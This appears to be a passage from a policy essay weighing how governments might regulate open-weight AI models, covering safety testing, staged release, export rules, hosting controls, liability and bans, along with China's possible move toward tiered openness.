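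In the Tech Policy Press article *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) would require safety testing for all models, including Chinese ones. He calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that the industry's campaign went too far. In his view, if ordinary use of a model creates foreseeable risks, its developer should have to reduce them, whether the model is open or closed.

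Testing would treat the same weights alike however the developer sends them, which avoids the inconsistency in the 2025 rule. But a useful test has to include hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and a university that wants to publish a model may not have that much. A threshold could spare small developers, but it would bring back the difficulties of compute thresholds.

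The results of safety tests on an open model also have to hold for years. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it after discovering a problem, but the developer of an open model has to predict what people will be able to do with it later, using better data and tools. Regulators might respond by demanding a wide safety margin, which could turn a testing requirement into a ban on the best open models.

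A three-month review would also add three months to the gap between open and closed models, which Epoch estimated at about four months. Foreign developers might not wait for a review. The United States could refuse to let American companies host an untested Chinese model, but it could not stop the developer from publishing it abroad.

### Staged release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access based on demonstrated safety, rejecting the choice between fully open and fully closed models. A developer might begin with an API, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turned up. Mishcon also favors tiered access, with accountability for professionals who receive more capable tools.

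The AI Diffusion Rule would have discouraged developers from testing a model privately abroad before publishing its weights. Suppose an American laboratory wanted a university in São Paulo to test a model above the threshold for three months before release. Because the weights were still private, the laboratory would probably have needed a license, with a presumption of denial. It would have needed no license if it had skipped the test and published the weights immediately. The researcher example in section 734.7 might have helped, but it is unclear whether it covers weights. This seems the hardest consequence of the mismatch to defend, because the rule would have penalized a developer for limiting access while it looked for dangers.

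A future rule could avoid this by exempting transfers to approved testers, on conditions such as secure storage and deletion after the test. But someone would have to choose the testers, and small or foreign groups could easily lose out to well-connected ones. Each additional copy could also leak, as the first LLaMA model did.

A Just Security essay on blanket export bans recommends deciding model by model whether to restrict exports. It argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Case-by-case decisions would spare harmless models, but they require officials who can judge a model quickly. Without published criteria, such decisions might come to resemble the June letter to Anthropic.

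### Controls after publication

Chips are an obvious candidate among what Khawam describes as the chokepoints where export controls might still work, and BIS chose them in November 2026. Chip controls are most useful against large training runs and do little against somebody who fine-tunes a published model for $100.

Hosting companies could also limit misuse. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a user would need 70 of them just to load the weights, or 18 at half a byte per parameter. Most people will therefore use such a model through a company that runs it for them, and that company can refuse dangerous requests or close an account. Stout also thinks policymakers should pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models. But a foreign intelligence service can afford 70 chips, and developers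 can distill large models into smaller ones that run on much less.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes making commercial distributors of open models liable for a proportionate share of foreseeable harm. It cites the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software supplied in the course of business and does not require the victim to prove fault. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful without restricting publication. But it would probably deter small distributors more than large ones, and compensation after a catastrophe would do little good. Liability would also be hard to enforce against an anonymous person who uploads a modified model for free.

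### A ban, and Beijing's alternative

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on.

The effect of a ban would depend on whether it applied to developers, distributors or users. The government could most easily enforce one against American developers, because few of them can train frontier models, but foreign developers would go on publishing. A ban on distribution could stop American websites and cloud companies from offering the weights, but users could then look for a foreign site or a copy on a portable drive. Banning use would mean policing files on private computers. Vagle's advice to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system would apply even more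 strongly to an outright ban on publication.

Adding a foreign developer to the Entity List would not ordinarily prohibit Americans from merely downloading its published weights, because the list restricts what people may send to a company. In July 2026 Uren thought the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list.

A ban would also affect allies that have built on open weights. If American developers stopped publishing, allied government projects that use open models would have to rely on Chinese models, train their own, or rent access to closed ones. Each option has drawbacks for a country that wants to control its own technology, and reliance on Chinese models would defeat much of the purpose of US policy.

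China itself may become less open. Cheung and Wang reported in August 2026 that Beijing was moving toward a three-tier system in which basic models are released freely, frontier models undergo security review and the most sensitive models are confined to domestic use. In October the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which treats Beijing's newly announced draft export controls as a sign of a possible shift away from its long support for openness.

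If China adopts such a system, it would greatly weaken the argument that American restrictions are futile because foreign developers will publish anyway. American companies that build on Chinese models would also have fewer new ones to choose from. Chinese developers could need official approval to publish the kind of frontier model that American developers could publish without it.
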